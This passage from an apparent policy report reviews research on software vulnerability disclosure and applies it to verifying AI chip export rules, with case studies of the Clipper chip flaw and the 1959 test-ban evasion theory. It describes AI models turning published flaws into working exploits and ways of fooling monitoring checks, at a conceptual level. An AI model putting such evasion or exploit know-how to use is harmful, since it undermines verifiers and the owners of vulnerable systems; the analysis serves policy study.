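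The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. When Arora and colleagues analysed the same data with a regression, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and patched flaws attracted more attacks than unpatched ones. Publication increased attacks under both methods, so that result is more reliable. Of the 153 cases in which the honeypots recorded attacks on a flaw during one of the nine periods, 37 involved flaws that nobody had yet published.

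*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used a much larger sample of 11 million real computers running Symantec's anti-virus software. Symantec kept a history of the program files its customers had downloaded, including files that nobody yet recognised as malicious. Once a flaw was public and Symantec had identified files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras could look back to see when those files first appeared.

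A study of 11 million machines found 18 zero-days, or flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them were zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. Most attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws turning up on fewer than 1,000 machines.

Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure. Part of that rise may come from how they measured it. They counted downloads of known malicious files before disclosure and anti-virus detections afterwards, and anti-virus software catches far more once its makers know what to look for. Still, at least part of the increase is probably real, since an attacker who has been saving an exploit for a few chosen victims has little reason to hold back once everyone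 has it.

Some attackers rush to exploit a flaw even before it is published. In 2011 someone used a zero-day to break into the security company RSA, and sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Bilge and Dumitras took this as an attempt to use the exploit as much as possible while it still worked.

Unlike the evidence above, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares one kind of disclosure with another, using security alerts from 2006 and 2007. In a summary for LSE Business Review, they describe a log of 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. When finders published a flaw to everyone at once, attacks started sooner and reached more firms than under coordinated disclosure, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. They attribute this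 to firms defending themselves earlier, which led attackers to give up earlier and move on to other flaws. Immediate publication did more harm when defenders were already busy.

An earlier paper by the same pair, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks in total under immediate disclosure. The effect on the total therefore seems close to zero, and the main effect is on timing. These findings are uncertain, partly because finders don't choose at random how to disclose. Someone may publish at once because the vendor has ignored them or because attacks have already begun, and such flaws could attract early attacks however they were disclosed.

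Some evidence also covers the release of details to a restricted group. Companies such as HP have run programmes that buy flaws from researchers, report them to the vendor and use the details to protect their own customers in the meantime. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) found that attackers exploited flaws from these programmes less often and less widely than other flaws. A 2008 version of the paper had found a delay and fewer attacks, but no drop in the chance that a flaw would be exploited at all. Of the cases in the software data, these programmes most closely resemble tiered access, and the feared leaks from them do not seem to have outweighed the benefits.

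The amount of detail published also matters. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) cites work by Browne and colleagues, which found that the rate of intrusions stayed relatively low while only a description of the flaw was public and rose dramatically once someone released a tool that automated the attack. In 2000, then, a finder who published a description but withheld the exploit code was keeping something useful from attackers.

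### Whether publication speeds up repair

The main argument for publishing flaws is that it forces vendors to act. Rescorla wrote in 2004 that there was no good evidence for this and some anecdotes against it. A year later, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang presented the first careful test, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that catalogued flaws.

The final version of the study, published in 2010, estimated that disclosure made vendors almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 4 per cent chance of finishing a patch in any week would take 25 weeks on average. If disclosure raised that chance to 10 per cent, the average would fall to 10 weeks. Vendors also moved faster when the flaw was severe and when CERT/CC published it. Open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

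That is good evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors, at least those whose customers want the repair. However, a patch doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it. Bilge and Dumitras cite a finding that a typical Windows user of the time had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms to stay fully protected. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang thought attackers bothered with patched flaws because installation was slow. Automatic updates have since removed much of this delay for phones and browsers, but less of it for servers and industrial equipment.

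### How often somebody else already knows

Nobody can directly observe how often attackers know about a flaw before someone publishes it, so researchers instead measure how often two finders discover the same flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 found quite different rates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, drew on rare access to a private collection of zero-days. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), searched vendors' records for duplicate reports.

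| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Just over 200 zero-days that one private group held | More than 2,600 flaws that finders reported in widely used software |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody outside the group makes the flaw public | A second finder reports the same flaw |
| Share rediscovered | About 6 per cent within a year | 12.7 per cent overall, from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for recent Android flaws |

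Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. The private group made its living from exploits and presumably kept the ones that others were unlikely to find. A second finder who also kept quiet would not appear in RAND's figures. Herr and colleagues looked at popular products whose makers pay for reports of flaws, so hundreds of people search the same code with similar tools. In their data, more than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This suggests that a new tool or technique often leads several people to the same flaw at about the same time, and that a flaw nobody else finds in the first few weeks may stay hidden for years. The flaws in RAND's study stayed private for 6.9 years on average.

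The higher estimate has been revised down. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the first published figure, 15 to 20 per cent within a year. Days later, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes, and the October revision gave the rates in the table.

Both studies leave out the most important case, in which an intelligence service finds a flaw and uses it without being noticed. No vendor then receives a duplicate report and no outsider publishes anything, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher than the measured one, but nobody knows by how much.

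### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla asked whether all this searching for flaws did any good. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw and can either tell the vendor, which leads to a patch and a public notice, or say nothing. If he discloses it, attacks follow on machines whose owners are slow to patch. Call the cost of those attacks *C*pub. If he stays silent, there may be no cost at all. But an attacker may find the flaw later and use it privately, at a cost *C*priv, before it becomes public anyway. If *p* is the chance of that, disclosure reduces the expected damage only when

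*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

Suppose the public attacks would cost $10 million and the private ones $2 million. Disclosure would then cost $10 million, while silence would cost $12 million if an attacker found the flaw and nothing otherwise. Disclosure therefore has the lower expected cost only if the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is above 83 per cent.

Rescorla had no direct measure of *p*, so he looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, discoveries in any one release of a program should become rarer as it aged. He examined four releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and also grouped flaws by the year they were introduced. Discoveries clearly declined only for flaws introduced in 1999. He reasoned that if the supply was barely shrinking, it must be so large that an attacker was unlikely to find any particular flaw.

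Even when Rescorla assumed that attackers would eventually find every flaw, he still counted the delay as a benefit of silence, since people generally prefer harm later to the same harm now. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, disclosure was better than silence only if discovery by an attacker was at least 12 per cent more damaging than discovery by an honest researcher. He doubted that it was, and suggested moving effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery.

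Rescorla admitted that his data were poor, and later work has weakened parts of his argument. Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and reported in 2006 that researchers were finding fewer of its original flaws over time. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, which is hard to reconcile with the way duplicates cluster in the first month. He also left out the pressure on vendors that Arora and his co-authors later measured.

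The inequality is harder to dismiss. At the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found, private exploitation would have to do about seven times as much harm as public exploitation before disclosure was worthwhile. That ratio is unlikely for a flaw in a word processor but more plausible for a flaw in a treaty check, because the verifier keeps trusting false results for as long as the cheating stays private.

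### The pace by 2026

Attackers still ignore most published flaws. In a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Jacobs and colleagues found evidence of real attacks on about 5.5 per cent of some 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. CISA put the share at about 4 per cent when it began its public list of exploited flaws in 2021. In 2025, CISA added roughly 250 flaws to that list, some of them years old, while the main public catalogue gained almost 50,000 entries. The list includes only flaws with firm evidence of exploitation and a known remedy, so the real number of exploited flaws is higher.

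Attackers have become much faster at exploiting the few flaws that interest them. Of the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras could observe under attack around 2010, 42 per cent were exploited within 30 days of disclosure. By CISA's figures for 2021, half of exploited flaws were attacked within two days of disclosure and three-quarters within 28. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots recorded attacks on a network-security product within six days after exploit code for it was released.

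Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, tracks the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation. It was 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimated that exploitation came about a week before the patch on average. The average can be negative only if it includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, so the 2025 figure reflects how common zero-days have become at least as much as how quickly attackers learn from patches. Of 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, Mandiant found that attackers had used 97 before there was a patch. Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-days in use during 2025.

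Seventy per cent of the flaws exploited in 2023 were zero-days, but exploited flaws are only a few per cent of the total, so this doesn't show that attackers already have most flaws when they become public. The figure also depends on who collected the data. Companies like Mandiant investigate break-ins at large organisations, where attackers are more likely to use zero-days.

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take skill and time, which gave owners a chance to install the patch. In a RAND study, professionals needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. Researchers began automating the work on patches before language models. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues built software that generated exploits within minutes from the patches for five Microsoft programs, but the technique worked only for certain kinds of flaw.

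AI models have made it cheap to turn many kinds of published flaws into working exploits. In 2024 a group at the University of Illinois tested a program based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87 per cent of them when given their public descriptions, but only 7 per cent without. A year later an academic system called CVE-Genie produced working, tested exploits for about half of 841 published flaws, at less than $3 each. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had selected 40 known flaws in the Linux kernel that looked exploitable and written working attacks for more than half.

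These results mean that a finder achieves less by holding back only the exploit code. When Browne and colleagues collected their data, a description alone led to few intrusions because few attackers could turn it into a working exploit. Now a reseller with no technical staff can ask a model to do that, if the model's safeguards allow it or if it has none. To withhold the method in 2026, a finder also has to withhold the details that a model could work from, and sometimes the patch reveals them.

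Models also find flaws that nobody has described, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. The 7 per cent in the Illinois experiment came from a model that is long out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptographic discoveries of 2026 within a few months of each other. The 2017 rediscovery rates come from a time when people did nearly all the searching, so they probably understate how soon a second finder will turn up now. Once several laboratories, and then the public, can run similar models on the same code, keeping a flaw secret may protect a system for months rather than years, as it used to.

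Defenders have the same tools and can use them to write and test patches. That helps wherever the vendor can send out a patch and the owner wants it, but it doesn't fix a weakness in a chip that is already installed. A model cannot supply the physical access and equipment that the 2025 attestation attacks required, although it could help someone follow a published design they would not otherwise have understood.

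### How much of this applies to verification

Chip smugglers resemble the attackers in these studies more than states do. They are numerous, want money, and are likely to copy a trick that works for somebody else. If a usable way of fooling a location check became public, the honeypot and Symantec data suggest that smugglers would rush to try it, probably within days. A government running a secret training programme is more like the attackers who used a flaw before it was disclosed. They used it sparingly against a few targets and went unnoticed for ten months on average. The number of attacks after publication is a poor guide to the risk from such an opponent, because one state that learns the method is enough to defeat a treaty check.

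Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that early publication leaves total attacks unchanged depends on attacks ending sooner. Suppose attackers exploit a software flaw from the fourth month to the tenth under coordinated disclosure, and from the first month to the seventh under immediate publication. They get six months either way. If the flaw is in hardware that will take four years to replace, immediate publication lets attacks start three months earlier but doesn't end them any sooner. The verifier then gains from early publication only if it uses those three months for something other than replacing the hardware, such as sending inspectors.

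The evidence on patch times also applies poorly to compute verification, because it comes from vendors whose customers wanted the flaws fixed. The attestation attacks of 2025 prompted action from the services that relied on the chips, but not from Intel or AMD.

Attackers exploit only about one published flaw in twenty, but they have tens of thousands to choose from and need only the easiest. An evader faces one particular check. If that check has a single published flaw, he will look hard at it, however difficult it is to use, so the low overall rate is not reassuring here.

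It is less clear whether rediscovery would be more or less common for verification hardware. Few researchers study it, so two honest finders will rarely find the same flaw within a month of each other, unlike with Chrome. But a state that means to cheat has a strong reason to search, owns the equipment, and will not publish what it finds. The RAND collection is the better comparison for such a state's laboratory, and most of the flaws in that collection stayed private for years. A verifier could easily conclude, wrongly, from the lack of duplicate reports that nobody else knew about a flaw.

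These datasets leave out undetected exploitation, because the studies can include an attack only after someone has recognised it. The gap is large even with millions of machines under observation. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-days, but their method missed another 24 from the same years that Symantec's own analysts knew about, partly because some attackers had aimed at very few targets. The gap would be wider still in verification, because the victim of a software attack can examine the damaged computer, whereas the computer used for evasion belongs to the evader.

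A verifier can reduce this blindness by keeping detailed records. Bilge and Dumitras could find attacks from years earlier only because Symantec had kept records of files that looked harmless when they arrived. Similarly, a regulator that kept the raw response to every location check and the time it took, rather than only whether the check passed, could search the archive as soon as it learned of a flaw and see whether anyone had been using it. This search would not reveal a false attestation of the 2025 kind, which looks the same as a true one. To detect one, the verifier would need to compare it with another record, such as the site's power use or network traffic.

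## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996: a government monitoring chip publicly broken

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip for telephones that gave the police a way to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in it. Most published software flaws hurt the computer's owner, but this one suited the phone's owner and hurt only the government that wanted to monitor the calls. The chip was defunct by 1996. The evidence suggests that Blaze's paper did much less to end it than some scholars have claimed.

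### How the chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone using DES, the standard commercial cipher of the time. As Blaze recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly planned an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the new devices. A February 1993 government briefing paper, posted online by the privacy group EPIC, gives the number as 9,000, for about $9 million.

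The White House announced the Clipper chip that April. It was supposed to work like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key, an arrangement known as key escrow.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its own secret key.
3. Police with a warrant intercepted the call and the block, read the chip's serial number, and asked the two agencies for their halves.
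4. They combined the halves, recovered the key for the call, and decrypted the conversation.

In exchange, buyers got a stronger cipher. The chip used Skipjack, an NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so Skipjack had about 17 million (2^24) times as many. Manufacturers could also export Clipper products, while American law restricted the export of other strong encryption as a munition.

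The NSA kept Skipjack classified, which protected police wiretaps as well as the cipher. Anyone who knew the algorithm could have written software that used it without sending the block that police needed for a wiretap. The chip's makers therefore built it to resist tampering, and the scheme depended on nobody extracting the algorithm. This reliance on secrecy went against Kerckhoffs's principle, and critics complained that they could not check the design for a second, hidden backdoor.

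### How Blaze got a test card

Blaze was new to Bell Labs and learned about Clipper from the *New York Times*. In early 1994 a group from the NSA and the FBI visited the laboratory to answer questions. He and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked half-jokingly whether they could publish a summary, and the visitors agreed. Blaze's *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (1994) appeared on several public discussion groups on 2 February. He left out any opinion on whether the scheme was wise, which he suspects relieved the NSA.

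A week later the NSA invited him to its headquarters, and he came home with samples of Tessera, a card for encrypting email and files. The card used a newer chip with all of Clipper's functions. It plugged into a computer, so he could test the chip without taking a telephone apart. The NSA asked only that he experiment with the card and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and agreed that he could publish the results. According to a 1994 article archived by EFF, a digital-rights group, he was an unpaid volunteer with no formal contract.

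Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study based on interviews with people involved in the policy, says Blaze was lent the card after his paper. But he did his experiments on the card, so he must have had it before then.

Blaze used a test card to study how the chip stopped its owner from disabling the government's access. Most criticism of Clipper at the time concerned politics or the classified cipher, and he could not settle either question with the card. By April he had found that a user could disable the government's access and keep the encryption.

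He sent his paper to a few colleagues and to his contacts at the NSA, who he says were "extremely good natured about it". He also submitted it to a computer-security conference held that November. The government therefore had several weeks' notice before the public heard, although nobody seems to have arranged an embargo.

The press got hold of the paper in May. Blaze says that someone he never identified sent a copy to John Markoff of the *New York Times*, who called him for comment. Markoff (1994) wrote in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* that Blaze had made the draft available to the newspaper himself. Both accounts could be true if Blaze supplied a copy after the call. Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish a flaw in technology the company was selling, but Bell Labs managers defended Blaze.

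The story ran at the top of the front page on 2 June. Four days later, Blaze told a mailing list where anyone could download the draft (*Paper available via ftp*, 1994).

### The official reply

The government responded the day the story ran. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not let anyone eavesdrop on a Clipper user and that exploiting it took too long for live telephone calls. It also argued that criminals would find it easier to use a device without escrow. An NSA official made the same argument to Markoff.

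The first two points came from Blaze's paper. The third was probably right too, but it was an odd defence of a wiretapping scheme. If criminals could easily buy something else, Clipper would catch only those who didn't bother. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, told Markoff that the government was counting on that. He gave the example of Oliver North, a security-conscious Reagan aide who overlooked the backup tapes of his email. A scheme that catches only careless people can still be useful, but only if those people buy the phones.

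NIST added that government researchers had already recognised and accepted that a determined user could defeat the government's access. If so, the designers learned little from the paper. The paper was more useful to Congress, potential buyers, and any police force that planned to rely on the chip. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist the government had chosen to help evaluate Clipper, did not think the flaw undermined it, but thought it was "good to know what the vulnerabilities are".

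Blaze told Markoff that several simple changes would fix the flaw, but that the government would have to restart the design. The government had already begun ordering Clipper phones, but it could have corrected the Tessera card more cheaply because the card was still a prototype.

### Whether the paper killed Clipper

On 20 July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would consider industry alternatives to Clipper. Markoff (1994), in *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology*, described the letter as an apparent compromise over Cantwell's bill to relax export controls on encryption, and Cantwell credited pressure from industry and privacy groups. The letter came seven weeks after the front-page story on Clipper's flaw, which makes it look as though the disclosure prompted the change, but Markoff's article didn't mention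 the flaw, even though he had reported it himself in June.

Gore still insisted that any replacement include key escrow, but he allowed the keys to be held by agencies outside the government. He also accepted an unclassified algorithm that industry experts could test. Blaze's paper may have contributed to that concession, but critics had been asking for it since 1993.

Clipper had commercial problems from the start. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the price of a programmed chip as $26, and AT&T's device cost over $1,000, while encryption software cost almost nothing to copy. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer, and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held, and they had alternatives.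 In June 1993, a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The escrow agencies would also have had to protect a growing database of keys that spies would want to steal.

The policy of key escrow outlived the chip. Blaze had found a flaw in one design, and officials spent three more years trying others. In July 1996 the White House proposed that private companies hold the keys. That October it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery, its new name for escrow. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on this, and more than fifty eventually joined. The administration gave up around the end of 1997, after the European Commission rejected escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it.

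Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in the dispute, including former officials, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners. They concluded that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel until 1994, doubted that privacy groups could have won without industry. Of the eleven, only Richard George, also of the NSA, gave industry little credit. He thought court rulings and public anger over privacy had mattered most.

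None of the eleven interviewees named Blaze's paper as the deciding factor, and Jarvis and Martin judge that technical arguments had at most a minor effect, though they acknowledge that other scholars give the paper more credit. Their 2021 interviews covered the escrow policy as a whole, so they are better evidence about why the policy ended in 1997 than about what happened to the chip in 1994. Technical criticism seems to have mattered more later. One interviewee, Jim Dempsey, said a 1997 report by leading cryptographers on the risks of escrow stopped the government from just asking people to trust it.

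Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the chip's end, but that escrow would have failed anyway. That seems about right. There is also little sign that the paper helped criminals, since few people had a Clipper phone to misuse and anyone could use other encryption. Blaze cites an official count of 3,194 wiretap cases in a single year, around 2010. Police encountered encryption six times in those cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the spread of messaging apps that encrypt everything by default.

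### What the secret algorithm turned out to be

The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, and cryptographers began studying it at once. By 1999 Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble the data. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key and did not extend to the full cipher, but it left Skipjack with a very small safety margin.

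This was broadly consistent with what the government had said. In 1993 it had let five outside experts, including Denning, examine the algorithm in secret, and they reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. But their published report covered only the algorithm. Blaze found the flaw in the mechanism that guaranteed government access, after about two months of work with a borrowed card. Even a competent confidential review can miss a flaw if the reviewers aren't asked to examine the part that contains it.

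### The comparison with AI chips

Clipper came up again in American political debate in 2025 with the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. That August, NVIDIA responded to Chinese suspicions about its chips with a post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, called Clipper a "debacle" and claimed that its flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also claimed that the 1994 flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

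Both descriptions get the flaw backwards. It let users block the government's access without giving anyone else access. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes Baker, who had made a similar complaint about press coverage of the paper, but disagrees with his wider reading of the episode. A mandated monitoring feature may well give hackers something new to attack, but Blaze's discovery is not an example of that, and is better evidence that people under surveillance will find ways around it.

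The commercial comparison is stronger. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* finds the parallels "striking" and warns that foreign chip makers could win customers by promising not to track them. It says American companies lost business over Clipper, but gives no source. Jarvis and Martin cite a 1998 government advisory report that did find commercial harm, but that harm came from export controls on encryption. Still, the fear of losing foreign customers did more than anything else to defeat escrow, and chip makers have the same fear now.

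Supporters of the act answer that location checks contain no decryption backdoor. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that a timed location check needs no new hardware, cannot read a customer's data, and leaves the location records with companies unless there is evidence of diversion or tampering. It also contrasts the bill's public process with Clipper's classified one. These differences are real, but a customer would have to examine the software to be sure that it collects nothing else.

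Proposals to monitor what AI chips compute are closer to Clipper. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that such monitoring would put a security weakness in every advanced AI chip and, at worst, let the government watch everything those chips compute. Even O'Gara and colleagues, who want more research on monitoring hardware, cite Clipper as a warning that their proposals may fail without strong protections against government abuse.

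Clipper and the chip rules both treat the user as a possible suspect and depend on secrets that the owner must not be able to extract from a chip.

The comparison is weaker on whether the mechanism is mandatory and whether it requires new hardware. NIST described Clipper as "strictly voluntary" for private buyers, though the government used export rules to encourage its use. An August 2025 text of the chip bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have made a location mechanism a condition of export, but the mechanism would not have had to be new hardware.

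In its 2025 post, NVIDIA distinguished hardwired controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Its location tool is still software, but it is no longer optional for foreign cloud providers. NVIDIA will also send inspectors to those providers' sites, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

For disclosure, the most important difference between Clipper and AI chip verification is what evaders can use instead. In 1994 a criminal who disliked Clipper could download free encryption software, so he had little use for Blaze's paper. A Chinese company that wants NVIDIA's best chips can try to rent them abroad, but it has no equally easy alternative. A published way to fool a location check would therefore help chip smugglers much more than Blaze's discovery helped criminals.

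## The nuclear test ban: an evasion theory argued over in public from 1959

In 1959 American physicists described a way to cheat on a nuclear test ban before anyone had signed one or built the network to monitor it, whereas Blaze found his flaw in a chip that the government had already begun to buy. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have been both verifier and prover, and they were still negotiating how many monitoring stations and inspections each would accept.

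### An agreement based on one explosion

By the mid-1950s radioactive fallout had made a ban on nuclear tests popular. Monitors could easily detect a test in the air or the sea, but if the debris from an underground test stayed underground, the only signal was a vibration that looked much like a small earthquake. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, called Rainier, in September 1957. Its explosive yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

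Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban. They agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, although Rainier was still the only underground nuclear test they had data on. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the network was supposed to identify 90 per cent of underground events of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. Western governments wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case and every member to have a veto.

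Edward Teller, a leading nuclear-weapons physicist who wanted testing to continue, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion. He compared a test ban to Prohibition and wrote that "the bootlegger has a great advantage" over the police.

Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked. The United States had just finished a last series of underground explosions, from which its seismologists concluded that small tests would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons, not 5.

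### Who wanted the theory disclosed

Teller had also suggested that physicists at RAND study how a country might conceal an underground test, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. In a report dated 30 March 1959, Albert Latter and three colleagues concluded that a country could muffle an explosion so that distant seismometers, which record ground vibrations, would register a signal up to 300 times weaker.

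If Latter was right, a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could pass for a one-kiloton one. An official panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction was more likely, which would mean that the largest explosion that could pass for one kiloton was 10 kilotons. Both figures came from theory. According to a State Department record of the briefing, James Killian, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser until that summer, warned the president that nobody could be sure without experiments and that concealment would be very costly.

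In July 1959 American officials debated how to bring the theory into the negotiations. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* describes a 9 July meeting at which a Defense Department official suggested a recess. He wanted to save the "ammunition" from the technical doubts until the United States was ready to propose a narrower ban.

In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian instead urged his successor to make a "complete disclosure" of the theory to the Soviets, including its uncertainties, and then propose joint experiments. If these showed a large effect, the United States might have to drop underground tests from the ban, but if the effect was small, negotiators would have a sound basis for designing a better network. A Soviet refusal would at least show the world that the Americans had tried to find out.

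The diplomats had another reason for openness. A State Department draft plan called the theory the main new development that justified a change in the American position. The Soviets had recently made real concessions on inspection, so if the Americans retreated without explanation, people would suspect them of wanting an excuse to resume testing. The draft also predicted that the theory would survive Soviet criticism and so strengthen the American case.

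Supporters and sceptics of a ban therefore both had reasons to tell the Soviets about the theory, and they differed mostly about when and why. The July papers record no one objecting that the Soviets might use it. The Americans assumed they were dealing with a capable state whose physicists could have worked it out themselves.

The British heard about the theory first, in confidence, at a meeting of scientists in London that summer. They accepted it but doubted that anyone could put it into practice, according to another State Department record. They also advised against showing the Soviets an American panel's estimates of how often inspectors would catch a violation, because the Soviets could challenge those estimates on technical grounds. British scientists then set off small charges of TNT to test the theory, and the results tended to support it.

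### The Soviet reply

The Soviets refused for months to reopen the 1958 agreement, but in November 1959 they sent scientists to a technical meeting in Geneva, where Latter and another physicist, Hans Bethe, presented the theory in the second week. Bethe was a well-known supporter of a ban, and Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, point out that this made him a useful choice. He later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale.

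Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, first questioned whether the subject was on the agenda. He then asked Latter, who had written a book with Teller opposing a ban, whether he had come "to help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that". One of Fedorov's colleagues argued that the supposed muffling would have essentially no effect, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. The Soviets also asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend time and money on ways to get around it.

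Historians disagree about whether the Soviets accepted the evasion theory. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the American participants, say that after several formal and informal meetings the Soviets accepted it but insisted that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Barth, who used the verbatim records, says they rejected it as speculation. Both accounts could be right if the Soviets accepted it in the informal meetings.

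The Soviets had a strong reason to dispute the finding, because the remedy was more stations and inspections on their own territory, which they regarded as a cover for spying. Unlike a software company, which can fix a reported flaw with a patch, a government that accepts a flaw in a treaty check may have to let more foreigners into the country.

The same incentive affected the argument over the October 1958 tests. Both sides used data from the same explosions to relate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude *M*. The Americans proposed

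*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*,

while the Soviets left out some of the data, recalculated other values and proposed

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 on the American formula and 4.2 on the Soviet one. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the lower American figure meant that monitors would have more earthquakes to rule out. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, about eight times the Soviet estimate of 3,000. Barth found no evidence that the scientists on either side were insincere, but each took the position that suited his government.

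Experiments did not settle the dispute either. The delegations discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 agreement could be read as specifying different seismographs. The Americans quickly built one that followed the Soviet reading and ran it in Oklahoma beside their own. Within eight hours, a small earthquake showed that the new instrument was clearly worse at detecting the signal the monitors needed, but the Soviets continued to reject the American data.

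At the same meeting, the Americans disclosed another weakness much more quietly. Studies during the 1958 tests had suggested that inspectors who visited a suspicious site would have only a small chance of finding radioactive proof. The delegation mentioned this in a session, put the studies in an annex and had their director brief Fedorov privately. The Soviets briefly denied the finding, and the formal reports of the meeting left it out. One writer later accused the American scientists of misleading their own public about inspections. Jacobson and Stein think the accusation was unfair and that the delegation did not want to distract from the problems it considered more serious.

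### A treaty without underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban that would exempt underground tests below magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviets agreed the next month, on condition that nobody tested below the limit for the time being. They also agreed to joint research, but not to the experiments Killian had wanted. *Memorandum for the Record by Kistiakowsky* records that the Soviets refused to include muffled explosions, which they called either useless for improving the network or a subterfuge for resuming weapons development.

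The Americans had already begun their own experiments with chemical explosives in December 1959. These generally supported Latter's theory, but indicated a reduction by a factor of less than 300. Officials still had no agreed figure in March 1963, when Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that a country could weaken the signal by a factor of 200. That was 20 times the Berkner panel's estimate for apparent yield.

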